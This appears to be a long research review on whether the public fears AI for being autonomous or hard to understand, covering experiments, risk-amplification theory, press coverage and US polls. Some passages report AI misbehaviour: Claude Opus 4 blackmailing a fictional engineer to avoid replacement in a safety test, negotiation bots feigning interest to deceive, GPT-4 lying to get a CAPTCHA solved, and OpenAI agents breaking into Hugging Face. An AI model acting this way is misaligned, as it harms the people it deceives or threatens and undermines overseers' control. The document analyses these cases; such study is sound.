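An earlier experiment found a broader reaction. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed people in the United States a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that they could only follow commands. They measured realistic threat, identity threat (much the same as symbolic threat), attitudes to robots and support for research on them.

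Viewers who believed the robots were autonomous found robots in general more threatening in both ways, had more negative attitudes toward them, and were more opposed to robotics research. A statistical analysis suggested that both kinds of threat helped explain the opposition, and that realistic threats were often the stronger factor. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because the researchers controlled which description people received but not how threatened they felt.

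The opposition to research contrasts with the Corion results, where autonomy didn't change support for bans. The two studies asked different questions about different machines, and a robot in a video has a body and may look able to hurt someone. The more interesting difference is that Złotowski and colleagues described robots that could refuse an order, which is close to loss of control. Corion chooses its own goals, but nobody in the story tries to stop it. The viewers may have been reacting to the robots' ability to refuse orders rather than to their independence as such. A self-driving taxi that plans its own route but stops whenever the passenger asks is also autonomous, and the experiment doesn't show how people would feel about it.

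A machine that manages a long task alone is normally also a capable machine, so people who fear an AI agent may fear that it will do their job better than they do. Livingstone, Bartneck and colleagues found that people perceived robots as more threatening after watching a video of a very humanlike robot that could supposedly outperform humans. Wharton's *The Real Barrier to AI Agent Adoption Isn’t Technology — It’s Psychology*, which is advice for companies, warns that full autonomy in agents causes discomfort, and that agents challenge people's professional identity by doing work that used to belong to skilled professionals.

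### Opacity as a separate barrier

None of these descriptions covered whether anyone understood the machine. The autonomous Corion's developers might have been able to explain every decision it made, or they might have been as baffled as anyone else. The experiments are therefore about fear of autonomy, and they are not evidence that people fear what they cannot understand.

Autonomy and unpredictability are not perfectly separate even here. The autonomy text presented Corion as acting spontaneously in an unpredictable world, and a program that abandons its calculations because of a breeze is hard to predict. Some of the small effect could therefore come from unpredictability. Conversely, a person in real life who says that AI is unpredictable may really mean that it won't do as it is told.

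*Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools* (De Freitas, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier research and treats opacity and autonomy as separate categories of resistance to AI, alongside emotionlessness, rigidity and group membership (that is, not being human). One of the researchers, Haslam (2023), explains the mechanisms for general readers in *Overcoming our psychological barriers to embracing AI*. On opacity, he writes that "because we see it as mysterious we tend to distrust and fear it", which he calls a fear of the unknown. He says autonomy threatens people's need for control and safety because the tools operate independently of them.

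This is the plainest statement by a psychologist that not understanding AI leads to fear. It also implies that someone could overcome one barrier and still face the other. For example, a patient may fully understand how an insulin pump decides on a dose and still want a button to stop it, or may have the button and still dislike a pump that nobody can explain.

But people can resist AI without fearing it. The review is about why people don't adopt tools that would benefit them, and someone can turn down a music recommendation simply because it seems arbitrary. Some of the categories also conflict. People who see AI as rigid think it always does the same thing, which would make it easy to predict. Haslam lists predictable movement as one way to make a machine seem less autonomous. Predictability is part of understanding a machine, but here it is also meant to reduce the fear of autonomy. When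 people call a machine unpredictable, they may therefore mean both that it is hard to understand and that it seems to act on its own.

*Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework* (2026) is about a real AI agent, OpenClaw, and similarly distinguishes opacity from perceived risk. It proposes that each makes users distrust the agent, and it counts loss of control among the risks. In that model, opacity can cause distrust without first making the agent seem dangerous. If that is correct, a user who distrusts an agent because she can't see how it works may not feel threatened by it.

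### Experiments that vary how well people can follow a machine

A proper test of opacity would change how well people can explain or predict a machine, keep its autonomy the same, and measure fear. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment, which was done to develop a questionnaire about robots. In it, 322 people saw pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station. The pictures came in eight versions, combining low or high levels of how well the robot explained itself, how easy its actions were to understand, and how predictable it was. People then rated the robot's transparency, their trust in robots and their acceptance of them.

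Trust and acceptance are not the same as fear. The scenario is also a poor one for studying fear, because a robot that needs to recharge its battery gives people little reason to be afraid, however puzzling its route. And the sample was too small to detect weak effects reliably. With 322 people split into two halves, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.31. All three effects of autonomy in the Corion experiments were smaller than that, so an experiment of this size would probably miss the effect of opacity even if opacity were exactly as threatening as autonomy.

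When the researchers looked at which questionnaire answers went together, they found that explainability and predictability were separate but related factors. So laypeople seem to distinguish between being able to say why a machine did something and being able to say what it will do next. Researchers who only ask people whether they "understand" AI will mix up the two.

A Chinese experiment hints that seeing more clearly how a machine works can make people more uneasy, even though we might expect it to reassure them. In *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees’ Trust*, Yu and Li (2022) asked 235 people with work experience to imagine a car company where an AI system assigns the tasks. Some read only what the system decided, while others also read about its reasons and process. The second group felt better informed, but people who felt better informed also reported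 slightly more discomfort, which included feeling unsettled by the system's decisions or resistant to them. Yu and Li had predicted this, reasoning that a machine whose thinking people can follow seems more human and therefore more of a rival, which is a kind of symbolic threat.

This effect is tiny. The fuller text made people feel about half a point more informed on a seven-point scale, and each extra point went with 0.18 of a point more discomfort, which comes to about a tenth of a point. The link between feeling informed and discomfort is also only a correlation, since the researchers randomised which text people read, not how informed they felt. Still, the result suggests that a fuller view of a machine can be unpleasant. Someone who learns exactly how an algorithm ranks her against her colleagues may fear it less because it is less mysterious, but she may also find more to dislike about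 it.

Researchers can now better measure how predictable people find an AI system. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) introduces a questionnaire for this and tests it in two studies. In one, the system sorted made-up shapes, so nobody had prior beliefs about the right answer. In the other, it judged whether texts were positive or negative, and people's expectations about the answers readily influenced how predictable they found the system. The studies varied explanations and random noise, a kind of control that research on opacity needs. They compared the questionnaire results with trust and with how well people could predict the system, but not with fear.

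No published experiment seems to have varied opacity and autonomy independently and then measured fear. Nor does any seem to have tested the full sequence that the theory of Waytz and colleagues suggests, in which a machine that people can't predict seems to have a mind, therefore seems autonomous, and therefore seems threatening. Each step has some evidence on its own, but the overall effect is unlikely to be large. If unpredictability raised perceived autonomy half as much as the Corion text did, and perceived harm rose in proportion, the effect would be about half of 0.16, or d = 0.08.

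### An experiment that would separate the two fears

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to design. Each participant would read about one of four assistants. The descriptions would vary in whether the assistant follows instructions or chooses its own goals, and in whether its developers can explain and predict what it does or admit that they cannot. Participants would then report how afraid they felt and, separately, how much harm they expected.

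The theories predict different results. If Slovic's pattern holds, the choice of goals should matter a lot and the developers' admission rather less. Integrated threat theory predicts that the admission should hardly matter. If people mainly need to predict their surroundings, the admission should frighten them even when the assistant only follows instructions. A fourth possibility is that opacity frightens people only when the machine is also autonomous and acts without anyone checking it first. This seems the most plausible of the four, because it would explain why people accept an anaesthetic they don't understand if a doctor supervises it, and a colleague who works independently if they can follow the colleague's reasons.

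It also takes the most participants to test. A study needs about 1,200 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an overall effect of d = 0.16, the average for autonomy in the Corion experiments. If opacity has an effect of that size only when the machine is autonomous, the study needs four times as many people, about 4,900, because researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own error. The four Corion experiments had 2,702 participants in total.

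Even a study of that size would share some weaknesses with the existing ones. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that reading about an imaginary assistant may differ from dealing with a real one, and that volunteers on an online platform may not represent the public. Their participants answered within minutes of reading the text, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts. A person who reads for years that AI systems act alone and baffle their makers might become much more afraid than someone who reads it once, or might get used to it.

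## How incidents, news and expert warnings reach the public

Most people who believe that AI's makers don't understand it got the idea from the news or from someone who had read it there. By then, several people have retold the story, each choosing what to keep. The public can therefore end up too alarmed or not alarmed enough, even if nobody lied.

### How a small event becomes a large worry

In 1979 a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had an accident. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) points out that the radiation released will probably kill nobody. Yet the accident led to stricter rules, reduced operation of reactors around the world and more opposition to nuclear power. By contrast, few people worry about radon gas in houses, though it is a serious hazard.

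Kasperson's group, which included Paul Slovic, proposed one explanation for both cases. They argued that an event's impact depends on how people pass on information about it and respond to it, as well as on the physical harm. At each stage, people can strengthen or weaken the message. The group called those who do this "stations". They include the scientists who assess a risk, the company or agency that manages it, the news media, campaigners, circles of friends, and every individual.

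The researchers suggested seven steps. Suppose a teacher comes across a report that an AI agent has deleted a company's files:

1. She filters the day's news and takes in this story but not most of the others.
2. She decodes it, which includes working out what an "agent" is.
3. She draws conclusions with the help of mental shortcuts. If she easily remembers a similar accident, she may assume that such accidents are common.
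4. She applies her values, and decides perhaps that companies shouldn't take this sort of risk with other people's data.
5. She discusses it with colleagues, who confirm her interpretation or talk her out of it.
6. She makes up her mind to tolerate the risk or to do something about it.
7. She acts, for instance by refusing to use AI at school.

Her refusal has effects that other people hear about, and the process starts again. These later rounds can harm people who had nothing to do with the original event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacteria, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25 percent.

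Hearing many reports about a risk can make people more worried, even if the reports are accurate. So can drama, disagreement among experts, and symbols that bring other dangers to mind, such as a mushroom cloud in a report on nuclear energy.

Signal value, as Kasperson and colleagues call it, is the part of the theory that matters most for AI. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in a system that seems poorly understood can alarm people far more if they take it as a sign that worse is coming.

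People may be calm about a machine nobody can explain as long as nothing goes wrong, then find a minor accident with it much more frightening than the same accident with a familiar machine. Psychologists usually look for a different effect of opacity, and an experiment that only describes an opaque machine, with no accident, would miss this one.

In 1988, the social amplification of risk was a set of hypotheses. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response* later applied them to 128 hazard events and found that social processes substantially shaped the impacts, in ways that depended on the type of risk. This supports the general idea, but the events differed in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of news coverage. The study also covered hazards such as radioactive waste rather than AI.

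### The chatbots that stopped speaking English

A story about Facebook shows how much a message can change on its way to the public. In June 2017, *Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) described chatbots that negotiated over a few books, hats and balls. Each bot had secret values for the items, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. The researchers then let them practise against another bot and rewarded them for good deals.

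The bots' reward depended only on the deal they reached, so when both kept learning, they drifted away from normal English. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that a bot might repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. The team wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so it let only one bot learn and kept its partner fixed. After every four updates based on reward, the team also gave the learner one based on human examples.

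Facebook mentioned the drift near the end of a blog post on 14 June, writing that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". A month later the magazine Fast Co. Design printed a strange exchange between two bots, together with Batra's explanation. The story spread widely at the end of July. According to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017), most Indian news organisations took it from the agency IANS, which cited Tech Times, which had linked to an Inquisitr story from the day before.

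Facebook researchers had supposedly shut down their chatbots because the bots had invented a language. The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News called it an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017). The Mirror, the Independent and the Telegraph ran similar headlines, all based on the same blog post, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017).

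Mike Lewis, who led the research, told the fact-checking site Snopes that "there was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down". The researchers had stopped some experiments and changed the reward for ordinary engineering reasons. The popular version was close to the truth about what happened, but in it the researchers acted out of fear, which made it a story. The Independent's article explained that nobody had panicked, but people who saw only the headline would not have known.

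The timing may have helped the story spread. On 15 July Elon Musk had told American state governors that once people were aware of AI's dangers they would be "extremely afraid, as they should be". Snopes doubts that both stories did so well that month by coincidence. This is plausible, but their popularity in the same month is weak evidence that one helped the other.

The headlines also left out a finding that has more to do with autonomy. Without being programmed to do so, some bots pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a concession. A bot that learns to deceive because deception gets it better deals seems a stronger reason for concern than one that garbles its English, although these bots were only bargaining over hats and balls.

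### The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 the alarming news came from the developer itself, when Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page "system card" describing the model's abilities and risks. Willison quotes the passage on blackmail. The testers had Claude act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace Claude, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also prompted Claude to think about the long term.

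Claude threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of the runs. Anthropic said that when the scenario gave Claude more options, it strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

The test showed that the model could blackmail someone and often would when it had a motive, a secret to use and few alternatives. The 84 percent rate applies to that scenario and does not estimate how often the model blackmails people in ordinary use. If one conversation in a million resembled the scenario, and the model behaved there as it did in the test, it would attempt blackmail less than once per million conversations.

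Press coverage reported the result but was less reliable about the test conditions. Fortune (2025) said in its opening summary that the test was fictional. Ynetnews' headline, *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*, misidentified the target, who was a fictional engineer at a fictional company, and the article mentioned the fictional setting only further down. The Decoder wrote that Claude sometimes "started showing a mind of its own". PC Gamer put the 84 percent figure in its headline, then said that it needed context.

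Anthropic had also given the model a higher risk rating than any before it. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explains that the rating was largely about whether the model could help people produce nuclear and biological weapons, but readers could easily assume that the blackmail was the reason.

The disturbing part was true, and Anthropic itself had used the word "blackmail", so journalists did not have to invent a motive as they had in 2017. Kasperson and colleagues observe that people tend to discount a reassuring press release from the nuclear industry. A company that reports bad behaviour by its own product is easier to believe, because the report seems to go against its interests. Such a report may also benefit the company, since a model that can plan blackmail sounds impressive. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, had complained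 to The Register in 2017 that corporate laboratories promoted their breakthroughs too aggressively.

A year later, Anthropic attributed the behaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) adds that the remedy was to teach the model the reasons for good behaviour as well as the rules.

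If Anthropic is right, people's fears can make the thing they fear more likely. Kasperson and colleagues anticipated something like this in 1988, with the example of protesters who block a road near a waste site and so increase the chance of another accident. The effect is more direct for AI because companies train models on text people have written, including frightening stories. News reports of the blackmail test could in principle have the same effect as science fiction, but Anthropic's explanation concerns fiction and similar text in general, and it is the company's account of its own model.

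### Developers who say they don't understand their models

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a much broader statement than a test result, which covers one model in one situation. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often "surprised and alarmed" to learn that developers do not understand how their own creations work. He added that they are "right to be concerned", and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

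He gives the usual reason, that nobody designs the mechanisms that training produces, and quotes his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". In a footnote, he concedes that people also understand many other things, such as economies and snowflakes, only in principle.

Amodei's remark about alarmed outsiders links opacity to fear about as directly as any developer has, but it is only an anecdote. He did not count how many people were alarmed, and those who were may have been reacting to the news that his company was building such systems anyway. He also has a stake in the subject. His essay calls for more interpretability research, which Anthropic does and hopes to turn into a commercial advantage, and for limits on selling advanced chips to China.

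Amodei also describes an indirect route from opacity to fear. If researchers could read a model's internal workings, they might catch it planning to deceive people, or show that it wasn't. Because they can't, the debate rests on theoretical arguments, which some people find thoroughly compelling and others laughable. According to Kasperson and colleagues, this kind of expert disagreement leads the public to doubt whether anyone understands a hazard. Opacity can therefore worry people who don't know about it, because they see experts contradict one another.

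Some developers' warnings are about the power of AI rather than how little they understand it. In January 2026 Amodei published another essay, the 20,000-word *The Adolescence of Technology*. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) starts by quoting its warning that humanity will soon have almost unimaginable power and may not be ready for it. This could frighten even someone who believes that engineers understand their machines perfectly. Kahn's headline presents the remedies as a better reason to read the essay than the warnings, so the press does not always emphasize the more alarming part.

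### Three ways to read the same break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, so a headline could be alarming without leaving anything out. But any headline would still suggest what kind of problem this was. Kasperson and colleagues write that people may conclude from an accident that experts don't understand the risk, that nobody can control it, or that the people in charge are incompetent.

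Each of these appeared in writing about the break-in. Ajeya Cotra's account of her surprise suggests the first. IBTimes UK wrote of "rogue AI agents", a phrase that implies machines out of control. CBS News led with California's lawsuit, in which the attorney general blames the company.

The difference affects what people fear. Readers who accept the attorney general's view may be angry at OpenAI and expect a court or a better manager to fix the problem. Readers who conclude that the experts were as surprised as everyone else have no obvious person to turn to, and only they fear AI because nobody understands it. Three publications are too few to show which interpretation was most common in the press, let alone among readers.

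### Thirty years of newspaper articles

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was, and marked specific hopes and fears.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but the share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled compared with the 1980s. AI coverage also grew sharply after 2009, so readers came across this fear even more often.

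The tripling is based on only 231 mentions of lost control in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz also counted a paragraph if just one of the three workers saw this fear in it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. A similar error rate here would mean about 45 false mentions.

Experts appear to have prompted some of this coverage. In one of the quoted articles, from 2009, computer scientists "impressed and alarmed" by progress debate whether to limit research. Another, from 2015, explains what worried Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Coverage began to rise after a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers, but Fast and Horvitz say the cause of the increase is unclear and also point to advances in deep learning.

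"Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence" uses New York Times coverage as a stand-in for public opinion, which is a big assumption. To check it, the researchers trained a program on the newspaper's paragraphs and used it to search posts about AI on the discussion site Reddit from 2010 to 2015. Talk of losing control of AI followed a similar trend on Reddit. Reddit users may have picked up the fear from the press, journalists may have written about what people were already discussing, or both may have reacted to the same speeches and films.

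More recent coverage seems to portray AI as both hard to understand and able to act alone. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites work by Sanguinetti and Palomo, who examined how news outlets convey "AI anxiety" by presenting AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of human control. If opacity frightens people mainly when a machine also acts alone, such articles present the combination most likely to frighten them, though an analysis of articles can't show what readers felt.

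### Fear in users' own words

*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) examines emotion more directly, using 2,428 posts from 2023 to 2025 in two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one about addiction to chatbots. A language model assigned each post a main theme, and another program estimated the emotions in it.

Fear was highest in posts about control and about technical risk, while posts about dependence on chatbots contained more sadness and disgust. Even in places where people go to discuss the harms of AI, the most common theme was their own dependence, at 39 percent, compared with 14 percent for autonomy and control. The theme counts add up to only 1,185 posts, about half of those collected.

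A few posts show warnings and incidents reaching the public. One user was "genuinely terrified" and panicking about dying young after following what experts said about AI risk. Another cited a story in which GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by pretending to have a disability.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that for some users, particularly younger ones, exposure to speculation about AI risk is enough to trigger panic. Their data can't support that, because they did not know the users' ages and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether AI causes distress or adds to problems people already had. An anxious person may seek out frightening material or join a forum about AI's dangers because of a fear that began elsewhere. The emotion scores are another weakness, because a program that looks for fear in text may find it in any post about extinction, including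 one by somebody who calmly thinks extinction is likely.

Only a randomised experiment could show whether warnings frighten people, and the studies of the New York Times and Reddit used only what people had already written. Their findings make it plausible that the public's fear of losing control comes partly from the news and from experts, but don't show how much of that fear would exist without news coverage and expert warnings.

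## What surveys show about fear of losing control

Newspaper paragraphs and Reddit posts come from people who chose to write about AI. Pollsters mostly question people who haven't, so they can estimate how common a worry is in a whole population. But they also choose the questions, and the wording can greatly affect the results.

### Two American surveys from the summer of 2018

Two teams had surveyed Americans about AI half a year before WIPO wrote about fears without citing any survey data. One team, from the public relations firm Edelman (2019), asked 1,000 adults and 300 technology executives an open-ended question about how the thought of a machine more intelligent than humans made them feel. Among the public, 62 percent expressed negative emotions and 37 percent positive ones, while the executives split about evenly. A 33-year-old woman expressed a fear of losing control, saying she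 was scared because AI "would have the upper hand on us".

Edelman asked people about the progress of AI and gave them a list of words to choose from. "Curious" was the most common choice, at 46 percent of the public, and 33 percent chose "concerned". Edelman concluded that curiosity wins out over fear, but nobody could have chosen fear, because the list contained "concerned", "uneasy" and "apprehensive" and no word as strong as "afraid".

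Around seven in ten people agreed with a statement that they were "scared" of the influence technology companies might gain through AI. Edelman's *Respondents See Benefits but Think AI Will Benefit the Wealthy*, the press release for the survey, reports that 81 percent of the public expected a reaction from a society that feels threatened. That figure measures what people think others feel, and some of them may only have read that others were afraid.

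The second survey is more careful. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for a research centre at Oxford. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they report that 82 percent agreed that AI and robots "require careful management". *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper on the same survey, rightly calls this an overwhelming majority, but most people would presumably say that railways and medicines require careful management too.

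In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, each person rated five out of 15 global risks, such as extreme weather and weapons of mass destruction, for how likely each was within ten years and how bad it would be. Harm from AI ranked near the bottom on both, close to harm from synthetic biology. The ratings are useful only as a ranking, because taken literally they would mean that people expected about eight of the 15 disasters within a decade, each seriously affecting at least a tenth of humanity. One explanation Zhang and Dafoe offer is that people chose answers around the middle of the scale.

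Zhang and Dafoe also asked what overall effect machines that do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human would have on humanity in the long run (wording from the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*). Thirty-four percent expected harm, including 12 percent who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. Twenty-six percent expected a good effect, and 18 percent did not know.

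In one summer, 62 percent of one sample had bad feelings about very capable machines, while 34 percent of another expected them to do harm and 12 percent expected a catastrophe. Unease seems more common than a considered judgement that the machines are dangerous. Part of the gap probably comes from the questions, since one survey asked about superintelligent machines and the other about less capable ones that outperform the median worker. The answers also don't show how people thought the harm would happen. Someone who chose "extremely bad" may have pictured a machine that escapes its makers, or a dictator whose machines obey him perfectly.

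### Concern since 2021

Annual polls track public opinion as AI systems change. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports how 3,488 American adults answered a survey from 22 to 28 June 2026, and includes earlier results for the same question. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

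| Year | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, around when ChatGPT became famous. ChatGPT is a plausible cause, but answers to the survey question can't confirm it. Over the next three years, AI companies went from building chatbots that answer questions to building agents that work for hours, while the share of concerned Americans stayed between 50 and 52 percent.

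If growing autonomy steadily increased public concern, this survey series should show it, but there are two reasons it might not. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is badly frightened now would give the same answer both times. Most people may also be unaware that AI agents exist, in which case greater autonomy has had little chance to frighten them.

The flat total also hides opposite changes by age. Since 2023, the share of people who are concerned has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The same systems became more autonomous for both groups, so autonomy alone can't explain both changes. Expectations about work may help explain the rise among adults under 30, as the share of them who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years. But that share also rose slightly among people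 aged 50 to 64, from 69 to 72 percent, while their concern was falling.

### One country, several levels of alarm

Other pollsters found larger swings. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a study with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on telephone interviews with 1,397 adults in March, found that the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives had risen from 44 to 55 percent in 11 months.

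The answer options probably explain part of the difference between Gallup's 39 percent and Quinnipiac's 55 percent. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent choose that. Quinnipiac reports only harm, good and no opinion, so someone with mild doubts has to pick a side or decline to answer. Among those who picked a side, 81 percent of Gallup's respondents and 62 percent of Quinnipiac's chose harm. Gallup's share is presumably higher because people with moderate views took the middle option. Gallup also asks about society in general, while Quinnipiac asks about people's own lives.

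The 11-point rise in the share of Quinnipiac respondents who expected more harm than good is partly due to people forming an opinion. The share with no opinion fell by 7 points, while the share who expected more good than harm fell by only 4.

A newspaper could report any of these figures for American worry in 2026:

- 80 percent are at least somewhat concerned about AI (Quinnipiac).
- 52 percent are more concerned than excited (Pew).
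- 50 percent describe themselves as worried, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which reports a survey of 5,154 adults.
- 39 percent expect AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a survey of 1,320 adults.

These results are compatible. For example, a person who is somewhat concerned about AI but equally excited about it, and who expects its good and bad effects to balance out, is counted in the first figure but not the second or fourth. None of the four figures measures the share of Americans who are afraid of AI.

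The polls agree most on work, where a growing share of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. That share rose from 64 to 71 percent over two years in polls by Pew Research Center, from 73 to 79 percent over one year in polls by Gallup, and from 56 to 70 percent over 11 months in polls by Quinnipiac University. Many of these people do not expect to suffer themselves. In the Quinnipiac polls, 30 percent of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21 percent.

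Rutgers also found that 30 percent of Americans described themselves as angry about AI in the summer of 2026, up from 19 percent in late 2024. The researchers used volunteers from an online panel and weighted them to resemble the population. This is less reliable than random sampling, but both surveys had around 5,000 participants and the change is large.

Anger, unlike fear, is usually directed at somebody. CBS News (2026) reports a May poll of 2,064 adults in which large majorities believed that AI companies encourage the use of AI to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use. These results would fit a public that is losing patience with companies and politicians more than one that is frightened of machines. However, the two polls had different respondents, so we can't tell from them whether the people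 who were angry were also the ones who distrusted the companies.

### Before and after the attack on Hugging Face

The dates of these polls make it nearly impossible to compare worry before and after the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. If people fear machines that escape control, worry should have jumped when they heard the news.

Pew finished its survey on 28 June, before the attack. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed Americans in February and March, then questioned mostly the same people again between 16 June and 19 July. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. But OpenAI did not disclose that its models were involved in the attack until 21 July, two days after the last interview.

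Annenberg divided its second survey into two halves, which researchers could compare to look for a change after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. They would detect only a very large effect. The margins of error for the two halves are 5.0 and 4.9 points, so the margin for the difference between them is √(5.0² + 4.9²), or about 7 points. The second half also started on 7 July, and most of it came before the disclosure.

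The Rutgers survey ran until 1 August, so some people answered it after OpenAI's announcement. But its earlier figure for anger dates from late 2024, and a rise over more than a year and a half could have many causes besides one incident in the final weeks of that period.

Opposition to new data centres in people's own area did rise quickly between Annenberg's two surveys, from 49 to 61 percent in about four months. When Quinnipiac asked opponents about three possible reasons, 72 percent named electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. People seem able to change their minds about AI within a few months, though none of these reasons concerns whether anyone understands it.

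### Questions about control and understanding

Fewer questions come close to the fear that WIPO described. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, June 2026) includes several, from a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Another is in an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults, which Futurism reports.

| What people responded to | Survey | Result |
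|---|---|---|
| AI will have consequences beyond our control | Reuters/Ipsos, reported by Futurism | 67% agreed |
| Using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes | Eom and colleagues | 69.5% agreed |
| Generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do | Eom and colleagues | 41.5% agreed, 33.3% disagreed |
| Generative AI is transparent about how it produces content | Eom and colleagues | 24.5% agreed, 46.3% disagreed |
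| Generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision | Eom and colleagues | 22.3% agreed, 52.8% disagreed |
| The pace of AI development | Quinnipiac University Poll | 51% said faster than they had expected |

The first two results are weaker evidence of fear of losing control than they appear, because both statements are very broad. "Consequences beyond our control" could include lost jobs, fake videos and higher electricity bills, as well as a machine that resists being switched off. Almost every important technology has had unintended harmful effects, so a calm person who knows some history would agree with the second statement.

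Agreeing with it also does not rule out optimism. In the same survey, 51.7 percent agreed that AI would have unintended outcomes that are *valuable*. Since 69.5 percent and 51.7 percent add up to 121.2 percent, at least 21 percent of people must have agreed with both statements.

The third result fits least well with the idea that the public sees AI as a machine that acts by itself. More people agreed than disagreed that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, can only do what humans tell it to. The descriptions they read beforehand may have influenced them in both directions, since Eom and colleagues first told them that some AI technologies work "without human supervision" and later described generative AI as "a tool". The survey also took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face.

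Someone can hold this belief and still think that the consequences of AI are beyond our control, just as drivers control their own cars but no driver controls the traffic. That person fears what many people will do with AI that follows instructions, rather than that AI will stop following them.

#### Which kind of opacity people object to

The result on transparency seems the most relevant to how hard AI is to understand. Nearly twice as many people disagreed as agreed that generative AI is transparent about how it produces content. Those who disagreed may have meant that nobody can follow the model's calculations, that companies hide what they trained it on, or just that chatbots rarely show their sources.

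Other questions about transparency are clearly about what Burrell calls secrecy and do not address the mismatch of scale. Quinnipiac found that 76 percent of Americans think businesses are not doing enough to be transparent about their *use* of AI. Rutgers found that the same share want employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants. A company could satisfy both demands by disclosing its use of AI in a sentence on a form.

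None of these results shows how many people believe that AI's own developers cannot explain or predict what their models do. Without that figure, nobody can tell how widely admissions like Amodei's have reached the public, or whether people who have heard them are more afraid than others. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 53.3 percent of respondents said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, so many people know from experience that chatbots can be unreliable. Most of them may encounter the difficulty of understanding AI this way, through errors as minor as a mistake in a recipe.

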